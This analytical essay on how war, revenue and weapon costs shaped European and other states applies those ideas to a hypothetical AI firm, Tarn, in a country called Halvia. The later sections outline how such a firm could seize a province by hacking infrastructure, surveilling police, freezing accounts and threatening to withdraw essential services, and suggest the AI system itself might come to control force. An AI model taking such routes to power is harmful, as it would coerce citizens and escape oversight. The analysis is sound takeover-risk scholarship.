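The method works only if climate affected the number of states solely through towns. But a run of good harvests might have let a country lord pay for more soldiers without any town growing. Abramson answers that farmers mostly sold their surplus in nearby towns, so better harvests would have helped those towns grow. He also calculates that the result would hold even if climate had a direct effect about a third as large as the effect of towns. That makes the finding fairly sturdy, though nobody can observe the assumption directly.

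### What wars did to the map

Counting every state equally gives an abbey on the Rhine the same weight as France. That suits a question about the typical state, but it is a poor way to find out how concentrated authority was across the continent. An alternative is to square each state's share of the total territory and add up the results:

C = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

C is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. If one state holds half of the land and two others hold a quarter each, C is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 0.375. On Abramson's own maps, C rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states fell only from 263 to 215. So both descriptions are right, because most states were tiny while a few large ones were taking over more and more of the land.

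War played a large part in how states gained and lost territory. Comparing the maps at five-year intervals shows which state took land from which, and each transfer can be checked against a list of 346 wars between states. A transfer counts as a war gain if the two states had fought on opposite sides at the time or just before. Being much larger than another state made a great deal of difference to how much land a state took from it in wartime, but little difference in peacetime. States that had conquered territory before also tended to conquer more, and states that had lost territory tended to lose more.

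The same comparison helps explain why small states lasted longer overall in Abramson's survival figures, which combine wartime and peacetime disappearances. Small states were the most likely to disappear in wartime, as Tilly's theory predicts, but large ones were in peacetime, often because a marriage or an inheritance merged them with a neighbour.

The great powers grew in different ways. Prussia grew mainly by conquest. The Habsburgs of Austria first expanded through well-chosen marriages and later took huge territories from the Ottoman Empire by force. France gained slightly more land in peace than in war between 1490 and 1790. Some of these gains were probably less peaceful than they look, since a weak ruler might hand over a province he expected to lose anyway.

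None of this proves that war caused the growth, because rulers chose when to fight. Large states that had conquered before started more of the wars, presumably because they expected to win. The link between earlier and later conquests holds up well in comparisons between pairs of states, but it becomes too weak to distinguish from chance when each state is compared only with its own past.

The trend also reversed. On a second set of maps, which runs to 2003, concentration stayed above 0.3 for most of the nineteenth century and peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War. By the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up, it had fallen to about 0.17, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century. Europe's governments had far more destructive weapons in 1991 than in 1900, and the Soviet Union broke up with its nuclear arsenal intact. Nationalism and a growing international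 taboo on conquest are two likely explanations. Tilly wrote about nationalism mainly as something that helped consolidate states, and paid much less attention to how it could break them up or to changing attitudes towards conquest.

### Why war strengthened some rulers and ruined others

War alone cannot explain the rise of strong states, even in the centuries when they were forming. Medieval Europe was also almost constantly at war, yet its governments stayed weak. Gennaioli and Voth argue that the difference was how much victory depended on money.

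They model two rulers who may go to war. Each can first centralise his tax system, but to do so he has to crush or buy off the local power holders who have been keeping the taxes. The winner of a war takes over the loser's revenue. If the two armies are the same size, the chance that ruler A wins is:

P(A wins) = R_Aᵏ / (R_Aᵏ + R_Bᵏ)

R is each ruler's revenue, and k measures how strongly revenue affects who wins a battle. If A has twice B's revenue, A wins 59% of the time when k is 0.5, 67% when k is 1, and 89% when k is 3.

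When k is low, the threat of war actually discourages rulers from building up a tax system. A richer ruler is a more tempting target, his wealth gives him little protection, and the war eats up the extra revenue anyway. For two evenly matched rulers the model gives:

R = (1/c) × [1 + (p/4)(k − 3)]

Here p is the probability of war and c is the cost of overcoming opposition at home. Revenue is 1/c if there is no risk of war, but only half that if war is certain and k is 1. War leads both rulers to collect more only if k is above 3, and the model does not guarantee a stable outcome when k is that high. The exact threshold therefore means little, but it is plausible that war lowers revenue when k is low and raises it when k is high. Constant fighting may not produce strong governments if poor armies can often beat rich ones.

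When money decides wars, some countries centralise and others do not. A ruler who faces little opposition at home has a strong incentive to centralise, because he will probably win and take his neighbour's revenue as well. A ruler with powerful opponents at home does not try, because defeating them would be expensive and he would probably still lose the war.

Gennaioli and Voth test the model with data on 374 European battles. They find that money became more important to military success after 1500, as fortresses and trained armies grew more expensive. Over the same period, the more cohesive states increased their revenue most, while some of the weaker ones ended up collecting less than before. Tax per person, measured against local urban wages, rose tenfold in England between 1500 and the 1780s and fell slightly in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a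 twentieth in 1780. Reforms in Poland needed the unanimous consent of an assembly of nobles, and its neighbours eventually divided the whole country among themselves.

Battles are awkward evidence because a ruler who expected to lose would try to avoid fighting. The history of Silesia is easier to interpret. Prussia took the province from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the annual taxes collected there. The land and people were the same, but Prussia replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials and suppressed the assembly that had represented local interests.

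### Armies that someone else pays for

The economic and military explanations partly overlap. Tilly always thought that rulers needed capital as well as soldiers, and Abramson's merchants stayed independent because they could hire troops. The explanations still differ on what drove events before 1790. The evidence on borders suggests that war moved a great deal of land to large states, while the evidence on towns explains why kings made so little progress in the richest part of Europe. In both cases, whoever controlled revenue tended to control armed force. An Italian city that kept its own taxes could defend itself for centuries, while an English lord who had lost his retainers and lived partly on royal favours could not. This pattern is an inference from several kinds of evidence, because neither set of maps records who controlled the money inside each state.

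By the same theory, a ruler who gets armed force without having to raise revenue from his own people should have less need to make concessions to them. Tilly thought many of the states that became independent in the twentieth century had rulers in this position. These states received weapons, training and sometimes a guarantee of their borders from the United States, the Soviet Union or another patron, in return for commodities or a military alliance. European kings had conceded courts and assemblies to get money from their subjects. A general with a foreign supplier didn't need his subjects' money, much like a government that lives on oil. His army could easily be more powerful than any other organisation in the country, and Tilly thought this gave officers a very strong incentive to seize the state.

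## Do costly weapons favour large states and cheap weapons small ones?

If rulers survived by paying for armies, the price of an army should affect how many independent rulers there can be. The best-known version of this idea is George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Orwell complained that newspapers had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought the answer would settle who held power for a long time to come.

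### From muskets to atom bombs

Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, though he admitted the rule probably had exceptions. He thought the musket made the American and French revolutions possible because gunsmiths almost anywhere could make one. Rifles were more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Tanks, battleships and bombers had since reversed this, and by his count the number of states able to wage a major war fell from five in 1939 to three in 1945.

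Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended national sovereignty. But only three or four countries could afford to build one, so he expected two or three enormous states to divide the world between them, never use the bomb on each other, and hold down everyone else indefinitely.

His rule covers both how rulers treat people and how many rulers there are, but the two don't always change together. A cheap weapon might help a province break away and still leave its people under a tyrant. Whether authority is concentrated or fragmented depends on the number of rulers.

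The sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed a more general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he argued that the way a society organises its armed forces determines who has "naked power", the ability to use violence, and that economic power ultimately derives from it. One of his main measures was the military participation ratio, the share of a population that bears arms. A ruler who needs most men to fight for him has to treat them reasonably well. If a few well-equipped specialists can win his wars and put down unarmed crowds, they tend to become a privileged class.

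Andreski did not expect a high participation ratio to produce small states. He thought their size depended more on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage, with strong attack concentrating power and strong defence dispersing it. He expected modern armies to draw in more of the population while political units grew larger, and he thought that one state could by then dominate the world. He thought even the United States would probably not stay liberal if it did so.

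For Europe, the argument is mostly about cannon. Bean's *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) tries to explain why nation states arose there. In *State-Building in Historical Perspective*, the political scientist Boix (2010) groups Bean with Tilly among the writers who start from military technology. On their account, cannon drove rulers to raise bigger armies and the taxes to pay for them. Siege guns could break down in days a wall that might once have held out for months. A lord who could afford a castle but no artillery was no longer safe behind its walls. Royal revenues did grow quickly in some places. Bean cites Spain, where the royal treasury took in 800,000 maravedis in 1470 and 22 million in 1504.

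The timing fits less well. Boix counts about 200 European states in 1450 and about 25 in 1830, but Abramson's maps still show 215 in 1790. The two counts may use different definitions. If both are roughly right, most of the small states disappeared in the forty years after 1790, when Napoleon's conquests and the settlements that followed redrew Germany's borders. That was more than three centuries after Europe's armies acquired effective siege guns. Cannon may well have helped the largest states take land in the meantime, but they did not eliminate the small states.

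### A region with 100 units of revenue

Some invented numbers make the logic of the weapon-cost thesis easier to examine. Suppose a region yields 100 units of revenue a year, and a ruler stays independent only if he can pay for a force able to hold its own against his neighbours. If that force costs F, the number of independent powers can be no higher than:

N = 100 / F, rounded down

At a cost of 5, there can be up to 20 powers. At 40, there can be only two, because the 20 units left over are not enough for a third. Above 50, there can be only one.

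The economist Rosa makes a similar argument in *The Industry of States and the Society of Nations*, treating states as firms in an industry. If cars are cheapest to make in enormous factories, and demand for cars stays the same, there is room for fewer car makers. Likewise, military and administrative technology determines the efficient size of a state, and so roughly how many states there can be.

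The formula gives only a maximum. At a cost of 5, one ruler could still own the whole region and pay for 20 forces. Suppose he starts with 30 units and his neighbour has 5, so that he can send six forces against one. The cheap weapon leads to conquest if six forces usually beat one, but the neighbour survives if one force behind a good wall can hold off six. Andreski's distinction between attack and defence therefore matters, and the same weapon can favour one and then the other. Boix cites the historian William McNeill's view that Italian cities survived the arrival of cannon because their engineers invented a new kind of fortress to withstand them. Orwell likewise thought a simple weapon helped the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

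A competitive force can be expensive even when its weapons are cheap. If it costs 0.001 units a year to pay, feed and arm a rifleman, and a state's neighbours have 40,000 riflemen, matching them costs 40 units a year. In Orwell's age of the rifle, rebels could afford rifles, but governments could buy them by the hundred thousand and conscript mass armies. Italy and Germany each united into one large state during this period.

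Rosa focuses more on the officials who collect the taxes. As a state grows, they become harder to supervise, and distant or very different populations cost more to govern. Suppose the cost of officials rises with the square of a state's revenue, so that a ruler with 10 units spends 1 on them, a ruler with 50 spends 25, and a ruler of the whole region spends all 100. No ruler would then have more than 25 units left for soldiers, so none could afford a force costing 40, and the region's rulers would keep fighting with cheaper ones.

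According to the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, whose work Boix describes, something similar happened in much of Africa before colonial rule. People were few and far apart, so controlling distant land cost more than it brought in. Rulers tried to capture people instead of territory, and several authorities often claimed the same place.

Revenue is also unevenly spread, and the total may depend on how many rulers there are. If one port yields 45 of the region's 100 units of revenue, its ruler can meet a cost of 40 alone, while most of the remaining territory would have to unite to do the same. Rosa reports a theory by the economist David Friedman that a single ruler tends to take over an entire trade route, because a string of separate tolls discourages the trade that all the toll collectors depend on. Rosa admits that the medieval Rhine was an exception, since its many lords went on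 charging their own tolls.

Small states can also share the expense. Four states with 10 units each could pay for a force costing 40, or they could pay tribute to a larger state for protection. But states find it harder to share command than to share the cost, as the towns of the Swabian League did at Döffingen.

Orwell's forecast is a fair test of the thesis, because the atomic bomb was harder to make than any earlier weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union did dominate world politics for the next 45 years without fighting each other directly. But most of the colonies whose prospects he thought hopeless became independent within thirty years. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, nine of which have nuclear weapons.

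Rosa notes that the number of states rose even where populations did not, as in Europe. He attributes this more to administration than to weapons, arguing that states are large when big hierarchies work better than markets and numerous otherwise.

### Why knights did not build large kingdoms

Medieval Europe is the chief counterexample to Orwell's rule. A knight needed a warhorse, armour and years of training, and a castle needed masons, stone and a garrison. No peasant could afford either. Yet between the ninth and eleventh centuries, authority in much of western Europe, especially France, passed from kings to counts and then to the lords of single castles.

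The weapons were expensive for a farmer but not for a lord. Suppose the region with 100 units consists of 40 districts yielding 2.5 units each, and a castle with a dozen horsemen costs 2 units. Each district's lord can then pay for his own force, and all 40 can defy the king.

A king short of coin could not easily collect grain from all over his kingdom and turn it into wages, so he granted land to fighting men, who fed themselves and their horses from it. Rosa links the rise of feudalism to the decline of the towns and trade that the Roman Empire had taxed. Once a lord had both the soldiers and the income that supported them, the king received only the service the lord owed him. As Bean points out, those military obligations were specific and limited, and nobody knows how many men the lords left behind to garrison their own castles. A king might lead an army whose members could easily have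 beaten him if they had joined forces.

Castles made it even harder for a king to control his lords, because a small garrison could hold out against a much larger army. A king with 40 disobedient lords had to besiege them one at a time, using troops entitled to go home at the end of their service.

Feudal authority was only partly fragmented. Rosa describes the lord of the castle as providing local security while his overlord decided on peace and war for all his vassals. How much the overlord's decision counted varied greatly between countries with the same horses and armour. Bean estimates that in the High Middle Ages the English crown collected perhaps three or four times as much revenue per head as the French crown. By the early sixteenth century the difference was only about a third. Knights and castles allowed authority to fragment, but a king with a strong enough administration could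 limit the fragmentation.

That administration also began to improve before cannon mattered much. Boix cites the historian Joseph Strayer, who traced the modern state to bureaucratic institutions that kings built before they used gunpowder. Rosa thinks the growth of towns in the eleventh and twelfth centuries also helped by giving rulers something to tax. Abramson found the opposite in Europe's richest regions, where towns kept the money and hired their own defenders. Both can be true, since a town's wealth strengthened a king only if he could draw on it.

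### Rulers who bought their soldiers

A ruler could escape his dependence on landed lords by recruiting soldiers who had no land or relatives in the country. Many Muslim rulers did this by buying young men from non-Muslim lands and training them as cavalry. These soldiers were called mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned", although their masters usually freed them after their training.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world to see how the two systems affected rulers. Their reigns were about equally long in the eighth century. During the Middle Ages, Christian kings began to stay in power longer than Muslim sultans, and the difference grew.

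Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers recruited their armies. A European king who needed his lords' troops had to bargain with them, and the limits they placed on him made his rule more stable. A sultan with an imported army needed local notables much less, so they had little leverage over him. Blaydes and Chaney suggest that this may be why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which English political leaders replaced their king and strengthened Parliament, happened in England and not in Egypt.

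Another possible reason is that a plotter had less to gain from killing a French king than from killing a sultan. Most of the French king's army belonged to lords in their own castles, so his killer did not inherit it. Someone who killed a sultan and won over the regiments in the capital gained nearly all his power. Dispersed force may therefore protect a ruler's life while limiting his authority. Philip I of France reigned for 48 years (1060–1108) but had little control beyond the lands around Paris and Orléans.

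Blaydes and Chaney find statistical support for their explanation, but the two regions differed in many other ways. Some of the difference in reigns may come from succession rules, for instance, because a king has fewer rivals where the eldest son normally inherits than where any brother or son might claim the throne.

### When commanders keep the army

Hiring or buying soldiers solves the problem of independent lords, but those soldiers can turn their weapons against the ruler. In Egypt, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large corps of mamluks and died in 1249, during a French crusader invasion. His son Turanshah began giving the mamluks' positions to his own followers, and in May 1250 the mamluks murdered him. One of their commanders, Aybak, soon became sultan. In 1260 another, Baybars, defeated a Mongol army alongside Sultan Qutuz, then killed him weeks later and took his place.

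The mamluks ruled until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. During those 267 years they often fought one another, deposed several sultans and mutinied when their pay was late, but Egypt did not break up into separate states. The mamluks collectively controlled most of its farmland. Individual soldiers received temporary rights to the income from a piece of it, and the sultan could take those rights back. A commander who broke with the regime risked losing the income that supported his men. He had more reason to fight for the throne in Cairo, because the sultan controlled the grants.

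In China, commanders eventually divided up the country. In 1853 the Taiping rebels captured Nanjing, and the Qing dynasty's regular troops could not defeat them. The court let provincial officials raise their own armies. Zeng Guofan raised the most important one, in Hunan, and chose its commanders personally. The commanders chose their officers, who recruited men from their home districts, so each soldier's first loyalty was to the man who had hired him. Much of the money came from a new tax on goods in transit, which the provinces collected and largely spent themselves.

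Zeng remained loyal and disbanded most of his army after it retook Nanjing in 1864. Other commanders kept theirs, and soldiers were still loyal to their commanders personally when the dynasty began to modernise its forces. After Japan defeated China in 1895, an official named Yuan Shikai trained a new army in the north, and its officers owed him their careers. The court dismissed him in 1909 but had to call him back when a revolution broke out two years later, because it needed those officers to fight. Yuan instead negotiated the emperor's abdication and became president.

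When Yuan died in 1916, after a failed attempt to make himself emperor, nobody else could command all of his generals. They and other provincial commanders kept their troops, collected taxes wherever they were stationed, and fought one another for more than a decade. A government in Beijing still received foreign ambassadors, but its orders had little effect outside the territory of whichever general held the city.

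The connection between Zeng's army and the warlords is fairly loose. The court kept appointing and transferring provincial governors for decades after 1864, and Yuan did not resist his dismissal in 1909. Private loyalties and provincial money made a breakup possible, but it happened only once no one was left whom all the generals would obey.

The warlords' equipment was not especially cheap either, since they used artillery and machine guns as well as rifles. But Chinese provinces were as large as European countries, and Sichuan had more people than France. A province, or even part of one, could easily afford a force that no village could.

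### Who can pay, and who gives the orders

Two factors predict the outcome in these cases better than the price of the weapon. The first is how far down in a society someone can raise enough money for a force able to withstand its opponents. The second is who controls that force from day to day, including who chooses its officers, pays its men and holds the keys to its stores.

| Place | Who could pay | Who held the force day to day | Result |
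|---|---|---|---|
| France around 1050 | The lord of a castle | The same lord | Fragmented authority |
| Prussia around 1750 | The king | Officers he could replace | Concentrated authority |
| Egypt under the mamluks | Whoever controlled the land grants | Commanders with loyal followers | One state, frequent coups |
| China after 1916 | A general with a province to tax | The same general | Fragmented authority |

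A fall in a weapon's price can change who can afford it without changing who gives the orders. Even if a province can afford the weapon, the ruler can still prevent a breakup by keeping provincial taxes in the national treasury and moving his commanders between posts. If he loses control of the taxes or the commanders, he may not be safe even when weapons are expensive.

An AI system can cost far more to make than to use. In Halvia, only Tarn can afford to train a frontier model, which by Orwell's reasoning puts the model in the same class as a battleship. But a governor who stole the weights could use the model by paying only for chips and any other hardware he wanted, such as drones, and some of that hardware is cheap. He would still have to find wages for his provincial police, whom the national treasury pays. Several parties might also control the system day to day, including Tarn's engineers,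 the generals who use it and perhaps eventually the AI system itself.

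## How does controlling a technology differ from coercing a population?

Someone who controls Tarn's system from day to day does not yet rule Halvia. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. An AI system gives the person directing it a great deal of "power to", but political authority is "power over" a whole population, on almost any subject, year after year.

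### Five steps from a capability to rule

Someone who wants to govern with a powerful technology first has to turn it into usable force or a service people cannot do without. He then has to make a demand, convince people that he will act if they refuse, and find and punish those who do. He needs revenue to keep doing this. Finally, people have to accept him as the one to obey, because otherwise he will have to threaten them again over every new instruction.

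Suppose Tarn's directors decide to take over a coastal province of two million people in Halvia. Their AI system can plan an occupation, but they have only three hundred security guards to carry it out. They could buy drones, but they would need people to launch and repair them. The system could also break into the computers that run the province's water pumps. Their most useful asset is probably the service they already provide, because the hospitals and the tax office depend on it.

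Tarn then tells the provincial assembly to hand over control of the police or lose the service. The assembly has reason to doubt that Tarn would go through with it, because a shutdown might kill hospital patients, frighten off Tarn's customers in the other eleven provinces and bring soldiers to Tarn's data centre.

If the assembly gives in anyway, Tarn has to check that several thousand police officers follow its orders. AI could make this much easier. Lazar notes that surveillance takes far less labour when software does it instead of people, and Tarn's system could read every patrol report and listen to every radio call. Punishing officers who disobey is harder. Tarn could freeze a sergeant's bank account if it got into the bank's computers, but it would need other officers willing to arrest him.

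Tarn is rich, but its money comes from customers who pay for something they want and can stop buying it. To tax a fisherman who has never bought anything from it, Tarn would have to find out what he caught and seize his boat if he didn't pay. It could cover its costs from sales elsewhere only as long as the Halvian government let it go on trading.

Even then, two fishermen who quarrel over a mooring will probably take the case to a Halvian judge. Mann names three ways to keep order without an authority that makes binding rules: force, exchange and custom. He thinks none works for long, because force alone loses its effect, bargaining over everything is inefficient, and custom doesn't cover new situations. Tarn can offer exchange and perhaps some force, but nobody thinks it has the right to settle the quarrel.

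The steps can come in a different order. Halvia's president already has courts, a tax office, police and a public that mostly accepts his orders. If he gains command of the system, he only has to connect it to an existing government. The same AI would therefore add much more to the president's authority than to Tarn's.

### Cutting people off

A company with no police can still refuse to serve people. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied a version of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Much of the world's money and data passes through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub with the most users. A government with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut an opponent out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

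One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In March 2012 it disconnected many Iranian banks after the European Union made it illegal to serve them. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, though a European oil embargo and American pressure on other buyers also contributed. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief. This was a real concession, but the Iranian government kept taxing and policing its people throughout, and neither the European Union nor the United States could appoint local officials in Iran.

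SWIFT obeyed the law of the place where it operated rather than choosing its own target, so the governments that could give its managers orders controlled the chokepoint in practice. Likewise, Halvia's president could probably order Tarn to cut off a foreign country more easily than Tarn could cut off the president.

In wartime Ukraine, Elon Musk made some of these decisions himself as the owner of a hub. When Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukrainian units came to rely on it for drone video and for directing artillery.

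That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast, but later corrected this to say that coverage there was already off and Musk had refused an urgent request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage that September during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south, leaving troops without communications. SpaceX disputed the report.

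Even on Isaacson's corrected account, Musk, a businessman, vetoed a military operation by a country at war. That is a remarkable amount of power, but he could not order the Ukrainian navy to do something else, and Ukrainian soldiers went on obeying their own officers. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones the following month anyway. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the American government more say over the service.

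Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that many countries are vulnerable to this kind of pressure. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the world market for cloud computing, the rented computers on which many governments and AI companies depend. A technology company could offer a small state help, withdraw a service or support its enemy, and so influence whether the state goes to war. She expects most states to have less freedom in such decisions. She makes a convincing case that states could lose autonomy, but this can happen without the company gaining any authority over their citizens.

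A threat to withdraw service is also strong only while the customer has no ready alternative. Suppose a shutdown by Tarn would cost Halvia 50 million crowns a day, and switching to another system would take 90 days. Refusing Tarn's demand would then cost 4.5 billion crowns, and Halvia might well give up something worth 2 billion to avoid that. It would be less likely to give up 2 billion every year, because after three years obeying would have cost more than the shutdown. A backup system that could take over in ten days would cut the cost of refusing to 500 million, and each new threat would give Halvia a reason to build one. Russia's central bank, for example, began building its own alternative to SWIFT in 2014, after Western politicians talked of disconnecting Russian banks.

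### Copying the system and seizing the building

A province can have only one effective ruler at a time, so if a governor takes control of it, the president loses it. If someone copies Tarn's weights, however, Tarn still has them and loses only its exclusive possession.

Mann thinks states have generally failed to keep their inventions to themselves, citing writing as an example. Temple officials in Mesopotamia first used it to record who owned what. It then helped the bureaucracies of the first empires run their courts and send messages. Around 1000 BC, simpler alphabets and parchment became common, and traders and village priests outside the state took the lead in using writing. Loose federations of small states, such as the Phoenicians, came to rival the despotic empires.

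Techniques have also spread from companies to states. The Soviet government used surveillance and accounting systems similar to those that Western businesses had pioneered. Mann concludes that almost no technique of power belongs by nature to either the state or the rest of society. Writing took about two thousand years to spread beyond bureaucrats, while open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months.

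Tarn's hardware is harder to copy but easier to seize. A data centre is a building with a power line and a few hundred technicians, and Halvian soldiers could occupy it in an afternoon. The engineers might delete the weights or refuse to give up their passwords, but they and their families live in Halvia, where the government could coerce them. Starlink was safe from the Ukrainian government partly because its satellites were in orbit and its managers were in the United States. It had no such protection from the American government, which later put pressure on another company in its jurisdiction when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military uses of Anthropic's AI.

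Building an atomic bomb required a secret design and a huge industrial plant, and for four years only the United States had both. The design leaked first, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed it to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design, but the Soviets still had to find the uranium and build the reactors. They tested the bomb on August 29, 1949. The Ford Library Museum puts its force at 10 to 20 kilotons, about the same as the bombs dropped on Japan.

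### What four years of nuclear monopoly achieved

American leaders expected the bomb to give them great influence over the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had predicted that it would make the Soviets "more manageable", according to *Cooperation to Conflict*. At a reception in London in September 1945, he jokingly told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his pocket unless Molotov stopped stalling. Molotov answered with jokes of his own to show that the bomb would not win concessions, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. When the foreign ministers met in Moscow that December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

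In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would control atomic energy and could punish violators without any country having a veto. The Soviets instead proposed that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months, with no inspections. Neither side accepted the other's plan. In February 1948 communists took over Czechoslovakia, and in June the Soviets blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to England and supplied the city by air until the blockade ended the following May. The bombers may have discouraged the Soviets from attacking the airlift, but they did not reopen the land routes.

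These results were limited partly because the weapon was scarce. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, none of them assembled. Another reason was that the American army had shrunk from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe.

Mann's account of military power explains why those troops mattered. An army can punish people much farther away than it can govern them. Where it can only punish, fear of a punitive expedition may get a ruler tribute, a promise of loyalty or an end to open rebellion. Controlling what people do every day takes soldiers nearby and a surplus to feed them. A bomber from England could have destroyed a Polish town, but Soviet soldiers and Polish communists could decide who ran it. Tarn would have a similarly long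 reach if it could break into any computer in Halvia, but it would have just as few people there.

Japan's surrender is the best evidence that the atomic bomb can compel a government. It came days after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though a naval blockade, months of fire-bombing and a Soviet declaration of war also contributed. Even with the bomb, the United States sent several hundred thousand troops to govern Japan afterwards. It kept the emperor in place and depended on the existing government, whose officials the Japanese were used to obeying.

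### Do nuclear threats work?

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, tested the coercive value of nuclear weapons using 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force. Such threats are called compellent, while deterrent threats aim to prevent an opponent from acting. Some demands came from several states at once, so the episodes include 242 challenger-target pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

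| Challenger | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons while the target had none | 16% |
| All other pairs | 33% |

After allowing for conventional strength, past conflict and what was at stake, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no reliable difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers in how often their compellent threats succeeded. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things, because an attack may destroy the city or territory in dispute. Using them would also bring sanctions and turn other countries against the attacker. A state might accept those consequences to survive, but compellent threats are rarely about the challenger's survival. American threats failed to free hostages from North Korea in 1968 and Iran in 1979, though neither country would have given up much by releasing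 them.

A weapon may still give a state bargaining power even if the state's threats have a low success rate. In a hypothetical example from a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of a disputed good and weak states demand 30%. If half the demands in each group succeed, the success rates are equal, but the strong states get three times as much. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley adds that states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could make their threats look less effective than they are.

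Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer this kind of objection. Only 51% of demands by nuclear states concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of demands by other states, so nuclear states were not picking the most serious disputes. But these figures measure the subject of a demand rather than its size, so they do not refute the blog's example.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found no sign of nuclear signalling in 44 of the 50 cases with a nuclear-armed challenger. By their count, states have made only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, and three succeeded: American threats to Japan in 1945 and to the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. They count the American response to the Berlin blockade as deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann's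 list includes no failed American threats from before 1964, so the diplomatic history is better evidence about the monopoly years than the percentages are.

Downes and Glaser's explanation relies heavily on surprise. A state that knows its opponent has the bomb can stay out of a dispute unless it is prepared to hold firm, so the states still involved when someone makes a nuclear threat are likely to be determined. A state that did not expect the weapon has had no such choice, as with Japan, which entered the war years before the bomb existed. An AI developer that suddenly revealed a new way to disable an army's computers might win more then than it could a year later, once everyone had planned for it.

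AI can also be used more selectively than nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack on a disobedient town would be absurd, but Tarn could suspend service to one ministry or freeze one official's files. Threats of small penalties are more credible because the person making them has less to lose by carrying them out. Threats based on AI would therefore probably work more often than the nuclear record suggests. That record is better evidence that a monopoly on destruction does not supply the people and institutions needed to govern.

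### Reaching every village

Mann uses General Motors as an example of a powerful organisation that doesn't govern. It ran car assembly and shaped the prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers, but it did not rule the territory around Detroit. A company tries to perform one function wherever it can find buyers, while a state makes rules on many subjects for everyone in one territory. Lazar's measures of power fit this contrast, since a company may affect a great many people, sometimes severely, but usually over a narrow range of their choices.

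Companies and armies can put a government in office and keep watch on it, but Mann argues that they could not do its work without reorganising themselves to resemble a state. Feudal estates did this when weak kings left them to hold courts and raise troops, and they became small states. If Tarn backed a friendly president, the president would soon have his own officials and police, and he would also need the support of people who disliked Tarn. He could then play the company off against everyone else.

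AI could increase a government's infrastructural power, its reach into society, as writing, coinage and faster communications did. Mann finds that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had a great deal of both. Mann thinks despotism reduced their reach somewhat, however, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This record suggests that better administrative technology does not by itself make a government either more or less despotic.

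If Halvia's government reached every village through Tarn's software, it would know more about its citizens and depend more on Tarn. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) argues that infrastructural power runs both ways between the state and private companies. It also warns that governments can use this power for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

### Did control of water produce despots?

Irrigation may be the closest historical case of an indispensable technology giving rise to political authority. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that farming in dry river valleys needed dams and canals too large for any village to build. Governments drafted huge numbers of labourers to build them, and the officials who directed the work became a ruling class that no one could resist. He applied this argument to Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China.

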